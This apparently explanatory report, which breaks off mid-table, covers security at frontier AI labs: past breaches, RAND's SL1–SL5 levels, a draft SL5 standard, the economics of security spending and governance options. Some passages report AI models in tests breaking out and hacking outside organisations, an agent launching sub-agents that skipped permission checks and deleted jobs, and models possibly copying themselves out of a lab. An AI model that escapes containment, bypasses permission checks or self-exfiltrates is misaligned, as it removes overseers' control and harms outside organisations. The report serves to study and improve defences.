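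None of the four cases with a known cause required an attacker to defeat a lab's strongest protections. Each lapse was also fairly easy to fix once someone noticed it. The harder task for a fast-growing lab is to notice every lapse before an attacker does. Anthropic began its company-wide security push in early April, within weeks of its two March leaks.

Outsiders found at least three of the five breaches. Security researchers usually publish what they find, while a lab that catches an intruder may keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. Labs could have caught and stopped many other breaches without telling anyone, in which case the public record makes their detection look worse than it is.

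The July test incidents are harder to explain away, because the labs' own accounts show how long they took to notice. Anthropic's earliest cases date from April, but it did not begin the review that uncovered them until 23 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff learned of their models' second breakout only after Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered told the company that they had not previously detected the activity either, according to Fortune (2026). However, Anthropic's tests ran on separate infrastructure without access to its sensitive systems, which one would hope are monitored more closely.

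All five breaches occurred at two companies, which may reflect disclosure and public attention more than the quality of their defences. In its coverage of the July incidents, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had disclosed no similar events, but that this did not mean none had occurred. By 10 August, Meta had disclosed one.

### Thefts that nobody may have seen

None of the five cases involved stolen weights, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which reviews four of them, mentions no confirmed theft elsewhere. RAND counted one or two leaks of leading models up to 2024, but as far as is publicly known, nobody has broken into a frontier lab and taken the weights of one of its leading models.

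How reassuring that is depends on how likely a lab would be to notice a theft and disclose it, so a clean record is better evidence against clumsy thieves than against skilled ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before looking at the public record, someone puts the chance that criminals have stolen a particular lab's weights at 10%. If nine in ten such thefts would have become public, hearing of none lowers the chance to about 1%. If the suspected thief is instead a capable state, and only two in ten of its thefts would have become public, hearing of none lowers the same 10% chance only to about 8%.

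There is some reason to think that AI labs are unlikely to notice skilled attackers. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* quotes an expert who warned that such attackers may plant hidden access in AI companies and use it to keep control of them. Mandiant has found at other organisations that this kind of access can outlast the logs that would show how the intruder got in.

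Two further incidents from the August Risk Report show how a gap in monitoring can hide a problem. In one, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's AI use. The agent launched other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied files instead, there would have been no damage to alert the company.

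In the other incident, a setting switched off the filters against biological weapons for eleven months on the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used. The setting also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic still had the conversations, and when it searched them afterwards it found no clearly concerning misuse. Investigators of a theft may have no such second record to search. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's conclusion that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

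The lack of confirmed thefts is even weaker evidence of safety for research secrets than for model weights, because the secrets are much smaller and easier to take unnoticed. Anthropic protects its weights by limiting how much data can leave its systems and requiring two people to approve access, among other controls.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, the set of safeguards it introduced in 2025, is meant to protect against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several new zero-days. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers from stealing its model weights.

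## How does the RAND scale measure a lab's protection?

The scale in RAND's 2024 study has five levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. The middle level, SL3, is easy to confuse with Anthropic's ASL-3, but unlike ASL-3, it is also meant to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a senior researcher who decides to steal the model.

### How RAND arrived at the levels

Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for governments and six were prominent in the security industry. The others were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs and two specialists in insider threats.

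Most of the 38 attack methods on RAND's list have succeeded in publicly known cases. RAND included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought the method was likely to emerge, or because several knew of cases that had never become public.

The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean a well-defended lab would probably lose its model.

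RAND uses these scores to place each defence in the level that matches the weakest class of attacker for which the attack scores above 1. Suppose that eavesdropping on the signals a computer gives off scored 1 for the three weakest classes, 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5 (invented scores). The defence against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks follow this pattern, so a lab that is worried only about criminals and its own staff can ignore them.

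RAND adjusted the lists in several rounds of consultation, partly because some measures depend on others and partly to provide backups in case a measure fails. It calls the resulting list for each level a benchmark.

### What separates one level from the next

Each level's benchmark includes everything required at the levels below it. The table gives some of the main differences, including how many layers of strict defence in depth each level requires.

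| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Where the lab keeps the weights | Who tests the defences | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Mainly in ordinary cloud data centres | The lab's own staff, at least once a year | No set number |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Only on servers, never on laptops | An accredited outside company | No set number |
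| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | In a few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | An elite outside team that has the system's design, its code and employee logins | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | In physically separate setups with few connections | An outside team with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services | Four |
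| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | On a completely isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices | As at SL4, plus a dedicated team that hunts for zero-days | Eight |

RAND's more cautious wording for SL5 is that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations.

SL1 and SL2 consist largely of ordinary good practice, such as encryption, prompt software updates and logins that need more than a password. SL2 rules out keeping weights on laptops, but in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still did so. SL2 does not address threats from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

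**SL3.** The lab stops relying on the honesty of people who work with the weights. At the lower levels an authorised researcher may be able to read the whole file, and can therefore copy it. At SL3 even authorised staff have to go through an arrangement that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests three:

- The lab offers a few narrow functions that its security team has checked, such as sending the model text and receiving its answer.
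- Researchers run any code they like on a server that limits how much data can leave it.
- Researchers work freely with the weights on computers that have no network connection, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

The benchmark allows up to 100 people to use the output-limited server, 50 to use the isolated computers and 20 to copy the weights. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Staff with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. The security team must have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger.

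**SL4.** Attackers at this level may have many zero-days, so the lab no longer relies on software for its most important protections and builds them into hardware instead. One such protection is a physical limit on how much data can leave the setup that holds the weights. RAND suggests an annual limit of about 5% of the weights' size, so a thief would need about 20 years to send out the whole file.

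A thief might not need the whole file, though. A copy that stores each number less precisely can still perform well, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful content is at least ten times smaller than the file. That cuts the 20 years to two, which is still long enough for the model to go badly out of date.

But the limit also applies to the model's ordinary answers. For a one-terabyte model, the limit is 50 gigabytes a year from each setup, or roughly eight billion words, which a popular chatbot could use up quickly. That helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they would do little good and severely disrupt legitimate use.

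The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, in which a processor keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed area that runs only approved code. They overwhelmingly considered it important, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against physical attacks on the chip. SL4 also calls for about 100 security staff, at least ten of them with hands-on experience of capable state hackers, and for the security team to have a veto over product decisions.

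At **SL5**, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection during training and most research. Several people must review anything that leaves it, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month. Nobody works with the system alone, armed guards protect it at all times, and there is no recovery procedure for a lost encryption key.

Customers can't use a model on an isolated network, so RAND proposes a new kind of tamper-proof device that would hold the weights and answer requests but be physically unable to output the weights. Similar devices already protect small secrets such as cryptographic keys, but RAND knew of none that could run a frontier model. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

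### Rating a lab with one weak side

Imagine a lab whose software controls meet SL4. It installs critical updates within two days, lets only approved programs run and checks every device before it joins the network. But 400 researchers can read the weights directly, and the lab never screens them again after hiring.

An assessor can start at the lowest level and work up. The lab passes SL1 and, assuming that it guards its data centres and logs visitors, also passes SL2, because SL2 doesn't cover insiders. It fails SL3 because any of the 400 researchers could copy the file or take a bribe to do so. The lab therefore rates SL2, despite its excellent software. If visitors could also enter the data centre unrecorded, the rating would fall to SL1.

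Averaging the lab's strong and weak defences would overstate its protection, because an attacker can choose the weak one. Suppose a criminal group has a 2% chance of stealing the weights through a software flaw and a 40% chance of getting them by bribery. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41.2%. Halving the software risk lowers that only to 40.6%, while halving the bribery risk lowers it to 21.6%.

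Real ratings involve more judgement than this example does. RAND accepts that a lab may reach the same goal in a slightly different way, and does not intend its benchmarks as a compliance test. If 110 people could use the output-limited server instead of 100, an assessor might reasonably still award SL3. Two competent assessors could disagree about less clear-cut departures from the benchmarks, so a rating is hard to interpret unless the assessor explains which departures they accepted.

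A level also applies to a single system, and one lab may run several. RAND considers five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the lab's own internal use, public use over the internet, and use on another organisation's premises. If a lab protects its public service to SL3 but keeps a research copy of the same model at SL2, a thief can target the research copy, so the model is protected only to SL2.

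### Levels for research secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco for their version of the scale, which covers algorithmic insights. They list 44 attack vectors, including six new ones, such as reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder or getting them to reveal a secret in conversation.

The experts judged how feasible each attack was and how well the proposed defences would work against it. Comparing the two produced a "gap score", which showed where a level was too weak or stricter than necessary. The resulting insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights.

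Each insight level includes the measures in the weight level of the same number and adds more. A lab can still aim for different levels for its weights and its insights, which a single number for the whole lab would hide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that pursues level 4 for its weights but stays at ISL2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

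Most of the added protection comes from compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. A lab can forbid its staff to keep weights on their laptops, but it can't keep research ideas out of their heads. The divisions become stricter with each level:

- At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it.
- At ISL3, the lab defines formal compartments with codewords, membership lists and separate confidentiality agreements, and its login systems enforce them.
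- At ISL4, the lab encrypts each compartment separately, so that a spy who gets a job there can reach only one area of research.
- At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff do all their work on protected insights at approved sites, and may have to live there.

ISL5 would be especially hard on AI research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection would be disruptive, but disagreed more about whether the protection was worth the disruption. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray signals were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered such measures essential for defending against states.

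### The SL5 Standard

RAND listed measures for SL5 but acknowledged that some of the technology didn't exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn that list into detailed instructions. The draft, version 0.1, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. Contributors thanked in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though being thanked does not imply endorsement.

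The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. Many of these controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance without replacing the original text. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain commands but lets each organisation choose which commands. Under the overlay, these should include operations on the weights, and one of the two people must hold the highest of five internal clearance levels. NIST has a separate project to write its own overlays for AI systems.

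The draft covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families, including access control, personnel, physical protection and supply chains. A lab that implemented all 43 would still be well short of SL5, because Thiergart and colleagues started with the measures that take longest to prepare. They expect later versions to add most of the controls that governments already require for highly sensitive systems.

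The design puts a lab's most sensitive work on a network that may link several sites but has no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where computers can use the protected weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and staff must use encrypted storage to carry out anything too large to send at that rate.

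That last rule could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, because the sites would need to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask for ideas. One of their own suggestions, which they call speculative, is to carry the updates between sites on physical media once a day.

The standard is meant to prevent sabotage and theft of the weights, protect research secrets and keep systems available. It also classes AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the lab as an insider threat, but this version has no measures specific to them.

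### Why buildings and chips come first

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding they need it. Designing a new chip or building a secure data centre takes longer than that, so that work has to start well before the decision.

The building requirements draw on the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, normally without windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping. The racks that hold the most sensitive computers need their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Adding these features to a finished data centre would mean rebuilding much of it. The need for outer fences and controlled areas also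 affects which site a lab should choose.

Chips take at least as much planning. Thiergart and colleagues want AI processors that block the host computer from reading their memory, encrypt the data they send each other, run only signed code and resist tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory protection relies on a separate processor and their security claims exclude physical attacks. A manufacturer has to build these features in before it sends the final design to the factory, so a lab that asks for them once a chip is on sale will have to wait for a later generation.

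Staff vetting may take just as long to arrange. A private company can interview referees and check the records it may lawfully see, but it lacks a government's investigative powers. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. If it can't, labs will need classified contracts, information from government agencies or new laws, none of which they can obtain by themselves.

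RAND generally recommends completing one level before spending heavily on the next. But if a lab has to climb several levels within a few years, RAND recommends starting on the measures that take longest while the lab is still working on the easier ones.

### Criticism of the scale

RAND describes its scores as a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND did not derive the levels from measured break-in rates, and nobody has shown that labs at SL3 have their weights stolen less often than labs at SL2. Showing this would be very hard with so few known thefts.

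A rating of SL2 or SL3 deserves more confidence than a rating of SL4 or SL5, because the experts agreed more about the lower levels. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3, but their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were fundamental. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

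Some of the numbers are also very rough. For a one-terabyte model, the suggested SL4 limit allows 50 gigabytes to leave a setup in a year, but the SL5 limit allows that much to leave the isolated network every month. SL5 is safer than this comparison implies because people review everything that leaves, but neither figure is a tested threshold. RAND says that setting the SL4 limit accurately will take more research.

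Another complaint is that "likely" is vague. RAND doesn't give a probability or a period, and both matter against a government that can keep trying. If a lab had a 90% chance of defeating each OC4 operation and faced five independent ones, its chance of defeating all five would be about 59%. Experts disagree so much that a precise figure would be misleading, which is a fair defence of the loose wording. But a lab's board or a regulator would learn more from a rough range for a stated number of attacks than from "likely".

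A fixed list of measures also goes out of date. SL3 requires a lab to install critical updates on its production systems within seven days. In the PaperCut campaign of August 2026, attackers were breaking into organisations about five days after PaperCut published its advisory. A lab that updated on the sixth day could have been breached despite meeting the SL3 deadline.

RAND expected its benchmarks to need correction. It defines each level by the attackers that level should stop, so security experts can tighten the measures without changing what the level means. But the attacker classes also date from 2024, and AI tools like those Hacktron used against OpenAI have since made a team of any given size more capable. A lab that follows the original SL3 list exactly could now fail to stop an OC3 group. An SL3 rating should therefore include its date and the version of the measures the assessor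 used.

The most radical critics deny that any organisation can keep out a determined top state. An attacker needs only one of many possible routes to work, and even US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, half-jokingly calls people who hold this view "security doomers". He accepts that the task is extremely hard, and mentions that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. But he argues that preventing theft is sometimes worth the effort and that model weights are a good thing to focus on.

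Brundage has a good case because the weights are so large. An intruder who has taken over every computer in a weight enclave still can't quickly send terabytes through a connection that hardware keeps slow. They would have to tamper with the hardware or get a disk past the guards. The limit would therefore make theft slower and increase the thief's risk of being caught, though it wouldn't make a lab secure against states. It does little to protect research secrets, which are much smaller, so the critics have a stronger case there.

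They also doubt that labs would accept the isolation SL5 requires, and expect them to adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The draft standard leaves room for this by letting a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

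## How much should a lab spend, and who should pay for defence against states?

A lab can always spend more on security, but each additional million tends to buy less protection than the one before. Economists have a simple model of when a firm should stop. Applied to AI labs, it suggests that a lab acting in its own interest will pay for decent protection against criminals but may pay for little or none against the most capable states. Defence against states costs far more, and much of the harm from a stolen AI model would fall on people outside the lab.

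### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should add to its existing security to protect one set of information. The firm starts with a probability v that an attack will succeed, and it would lose an amount L if that happened. It then chooses how much extra to spend, z. (In the original, L also allows for the chance that nobody attacks. The examples here assume that somebody does.) One of the two families of formulas they used for the remaining probability of a breach, S, is:

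S = v / (αz + 1)^β

Here α and β describe how effectively spending reduces risk. When β is 1, spending 1/α halves the original risk. That takes $1 million if α is 1 per $1 million, and $2 million if α is 0.5 per $1 million.

The firm wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, S × L + z. That total is lowest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. In calculus terms, setting the derivative to zero gives:

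αβvL / (αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1

With β = 1, solving for z gives:

z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

If αvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar fails to pay for itself, and the firm should spend nothing extra.

Suppose a lab has a 40% chance of losing its weights, the loss would cost it $1,000 million, and the first $1 million it spends on security would halve the risk. Then αvL is 400, its square root is 20, and the best amount to spend is $19 million. This reduces the risk to 0.4/20, or 2%. The lab's total expected cost, including the security spending, falls from $400 million to $39 million. All figures in this example are invented for illustration.

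A lab can reach the same answer without calculus. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) recommends asking whether each additional million dollars would save more than a million. In the example, the first million cuts the risk from 40% to 20%, which saves $200 million. The nineteenth saves about $1.05 million and the twentieth $0.95 million, so the lab should stop at nineteen.

A lab with several things to protect can spend each million where it reduces expected losses most, which may not be where the lab is most vulnerable. Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas covers information so exposed that protecting it costs too much. Their example is a firm's plan to sell one of its businesses, which may already be close to public knowledge. A research idea that hundreds of employees know may be similar.

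### Stronger attackers and wider losses

Now suppose attackers improve so much that each million dollars buys half as much protection, which lowers α to 0.5. The best amount to spend rises from $19 million to $26.3 million, and even then the remaining risk rises from 2% to 2.8%. If the lab keeps spending $19 million, the risk rises to 3.8%.

Labs faced a change of this kind in December 2026, when encryption they had already paid for lost some of its expected life. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries that threaten cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Three days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had brought forward a security overhaul they had planned for "several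 years out".

The model also shows what happens when other people bear most of the loss. Suppose a theft would cost society 100 times what it costs the lab, perhaps because the thief uses the stolen AI model for cyberattacks. With the original α of 1, the best spending for society is $199 million, which lowers the risk to 0.2%. The lab would still choose $19 million, because spending the other $180 million would reduce its own expected loss by only $18 million, even though it would reduce society's by $1,800 million.

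The gap is even wider for an attacker who is expensive to stop. If halving the risk costs $400 million, αvL for the lab is 1, so the lab's best spending is zero, while society's is $3.6 billion.

| Case | Cost of halving the original risk | Loss from a theft | Spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own interest | $1m | $1bn | $19m | 2% |
| Stronger attackers, spending adjusted | $2m | $1bn | $26.3m | 2.8% |
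| Stronger attackers, spending unchanged | $2m | $1bn | $19m | 3.8% |
| Society's interest | $1m | $100bn | $199m | 0.2% |
| Very costly defence, lab's own interest | $400m | $1bn | $0 | 40% |
| Very costly defence, society's interest | $400m | $100bn | $3.6bn | 4% |

### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both their families of formulas, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing extra. In the first example that expected loss is $400 million, so the ceiling is $147 million. A lab shouldn't treat 37% as a target. When β is 1 the ceiling is only 25%, and the lab's $19 million is less than 5% of the expected loss.

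The ceiling holds when each extra million cuts the remaining risk by no larger a proportion than the million before it. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) explains that Baryshnikov and Lelarge proved this independently. Some of the most important defences at a frontier lab don't meet this condition. A half-built isolated data centre protects nothing, so the last few million dollars spent on it may provide most of the benefit. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs like these can push the best level of spending above their ceiling.

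They also exclude catastrophes. The model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets", because it counts a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. Few governments would accept that assumption for the theft of an AI model that could help someone build a weapon. The $199 million and $3.6 billion above therefore can't serve as budgets, and show only that society would want much more protection than the lab would buy.

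The model covers a single period, but a lab has to defend itself every year. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, extended it by treating security as a stock of equipment, software and skills that wears out. Suppose the lab in the first example faces the same threat every year and requires a 10% return on its money. If its defences lose value at a rate of 50% a year, it should hold $24.8 million worth of them and spend $12.4 million a year replacing what wears out. At a rate of 80%, replacement costs $16.1 million a year and the remaining risk rises from about 1.5% to 1.9%.

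Gordon and Loeb also assume that the threat stays the same whatever the firm does, but real attackers look for another way in. Later models deal with parts of this problem. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* lets attackers choose their own spending, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows for attacks that come in bursts. But none of these models can provide the numbers a lab most needs: the chance of a theft, the damage it would do and how much each million spent on defence would help.

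### What strong security costs

Headcounts give a rough idea of what labs have spent. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recalls that in 2022 he and one colleague were Anthropic's whole security team, both part-time. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people and expected to double soon. RAND's benchmark for SL4 is about 100 people. At an assumed $500,000 each, their salaries would come to $50 million a year, not counting any special hardware.

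A company that spends billions on computing could afford that. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the risks labs describe and the money they spend on security. She thinks labs could do much more and that governments should require it.

SL5, the level meant to defend against the most capable states, is a much larger undertaking. Ladish guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he cautioned that he had no well-calibrated estimate. He also cited a RAND estimate that some of the necessary research and development might take up to five years.

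RAND has since become more optimistic about protecting finished models while they are in use. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that engineers could build SL5 facilities for running these models with existing technology. The design relies on strict separation between parts of the system and on data diodes, devices that physically limit data to travelling in one direction. The facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab couldn't train its next model in one, and would find it hard to run a popular chatbot from one.

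Training and research at SL5 remain further off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, without a change of course, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say one of the main uses for their draft standard is at a lab close to automating AI research. They expect such a lab to earn more from its internal research than from serving customers. If they are right, cutting the most capable models off from the internet would cost the lab less revenue than it would today.

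Buildings are the largest single expense with a published estimate. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would need "tens of billions in funding". Delays add to the cost. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* calculates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. A lab that had to wait a year for shielded rooms would face a similar loss, although the calculation was not about security.

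Labs may worry most that tighter security will slow their research. In *Security*, Thiergart warned that dividing up information as strictly as US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She added that government clearances take too long, that many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site. A lab whose research slows by 10% falls about five weeks behind in a year. Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown, so supporters and critics of SL5 are both guessing the size of what may be its largest drawback.

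### Leaving it to the labs

Labs already have good reasons to protect their models, since the weights are expensive and a theft would embarrass the company. The largest labs can also afford excellent engineers. Ladish thinks these incentives may be enough to get labs to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5.

The Institute for Progress gives two reasons why labs have too little incentive to pay for defence against states. First, they bear only part of the harm from an attack. If a foreign government hid a back door in a model for use in a future war, the lab's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. Second, labs compete, so one that pays for expensive security while its rivals don't will fall behind. Anthropic, for example, has declined to promise SL4 on its own.

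Making labs legally liable for the harm from a theft would narrow the gap between their losses and society's. In the earlier example, a lab that had to cover the full $100 billion would choose to spend $199 million. But a lab can't pay more than it owns, and a court might never learn who stole the model or what they did with it. Liability would therefore work better for moderate losses than for the catastrophes that make SL5 seem worthwhile.

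### Compelling labs to pay

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares four ways to strengthen security at US labs. It is based on a study of existing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

| Approach | Who takes part | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
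|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want government business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Developers that volunteer | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | Low | Low | Light |

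Mitch and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement, since none of the approaches yet existed for AI in the form they describe. Under the strictest approach, Congress would create an institute in the Department of Commerce that could inspect labs, try to break into them, fine them and suspend their operations. Labs would still pay for their own defences, but the rules would deal with the competition problem because no lab could save money by neglecting security that its US rivals had to buy.

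That may be one reason a lab would ask for regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require frontier developers, and the companies that run and use AI models, to secure the systems they control. Mitch and colleagues point out that strict rules can also shut out smaller companies that can't afford to comply, so a large lab's support for such rules is partly self-interested. The rules could slow even the large labs and give an advantage to foreign competitors not bound by them.

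The choice depends mainly on how much harm a theft could do. Mitch and colleagues think strict government rules may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements if the danger is smaller. They concede there is little precedent. A regulator can estimate the damage from a nuclear accident partly by looking at past ones, but nobody has seen what a hostile state would do with a stolen frontier model.

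### What only a government can provide

Regulation can make a lab spend more, but it can't buy some of what it needs to defend itself against a state. A lab can't intercept a foreign spy agency's messages to learn that it has become a target, or search government records before it hires someone. The people it hires to test its defences can't lawfully threaten its employees or break into its suppliers, as a hostile state might.

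The Institute for Progress therefore proposes a national programme lasting two to three years. Intelligence agencies would warn labs about threats and speed up clearances for key staff. Other agencies would develop screening for people with sensitive access, with the rules at US nuclear plants as a precedent. Every three months the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test strategically important AI systems by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and the kind of logins an insider would have.

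The government would also pay for buildings. It would begin with a feasibility study and then build small prototypes that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these could house a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale data centres would follow. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

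The essay describes the aim as "optionality". Like the SL5 Task Force's plan, the programme would let labs move to SL5 quickly if they needed to, without slowing research in the meantime. The weakness is that the option doesn't stop attackers until labs use it. Someone still has to decide when to do that, and competition may make delay especially tempting at that point.

Governments are not obviously better at defence than the labs. Ladish points out that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million personnel records from the US government and obtained plans for the F-35 fighter through less secure contractors. He thinks technology companies employ most of the best defenders, while governments have the best attackers. This suggests that government agencies should test the labs' defences and engineers at the labs should build them.

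A reasonable split would have labs pay for SL3 and most of SL4, with regulation to stop them from undercutting one another. Taxpayers would fund the intelligence, the vetting and the first SL5 buildings, which protect the public more than they protect any one company. Labs that use the buildings could pay rent, so that the public doesn't subsidise work they would have done anyway.

### The case against very high security

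Some critics think SL5 would protect a lead that lasts only months. Downloadable models have trailed the best ones in hacking ability by less than a year, so a thief may gain little over someone who waits. This weakens the case for SL5. If the short lead halved society's loss in the example of very costly defence, the best level of spending would fall from $3.6 billion to about $2.4 billion. But the loss would have to fall a hundredfold before the best level of spending reached zero.

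A few months may also matter more if AI begins to automate AI research. Thiergart argues that two countries with equally advanced AI at that point would have a strong incentive to sabotage each other's models, and that the victim might never catch up. If she is right, security still matters after rivals have caught up, because it protects the lab's own work from sabotage. The argument depends on research speeding up as sharply as she expects, and it supports protecting models from tampering more than keeping them secret.

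Another objection is that a lab's most valuable knowledge can leave with its employees. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about the company's chip designs. Researchers also change jobs legally and remember what they learned. Very strict rules could make this worse by driving researchers to a less secure rival. This is a strong objection to spending billions on hiding research ideas, but a weaker one to protecting weights, which nobody can memorise.

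Secrecy can also hide a lab's mistakes. If only a few cleared employees may examine a model, outside researchers can't check the lab's safety claims, and staff in one compartment may not know about a problem in another. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was already working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" strategy. Cleared inspectors and legal protection for whistleblowers would help, and Mitch and colleagues include inspections and whistleblower protection in their strictest option. But these measures wouldn't fully replace the many independent researchers who can test a model that is open to the public.

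The most serious objection is that the government itself could abuse its control of the models. Ladish favours a partnership but is "quite worried" about a state gaining exclusive control of such a powerful technology, given how governments have abused power in the past. SL5 would make exclusive control easier by gathering the best models in a few guarded buildings. The Institute for Progress would have the government own those buildings, but its essay doesn't explain who could stop officials from misusing the models inside.

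Other kinds of help carry less of this risk. An agency can warn a lab about spies or vet its staff without having access to its models. Testing falls in between, because an agency that tests a lab's defences by breaking in every three months also learns how to break in without permission. Government-owned data centres need the firmest limits, and legislators would find it easier to set rules on who may use the models before labs move any models there.

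## What have labs promised, and do the promises rise with the threat?

Frontier labs make their main security promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies that state the safeguards a lab will have once its models reach certain capabilities. Most frameworks call for stronger security as a lab's own models become more capable. They contain far fewer commitments to strengthen security as attackers improve. Labs can also rewrite the frameworks at any time. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

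### Five frameworks compared

| Lab and date of text | What calls for stronger security | Attackers it names | Duty to keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
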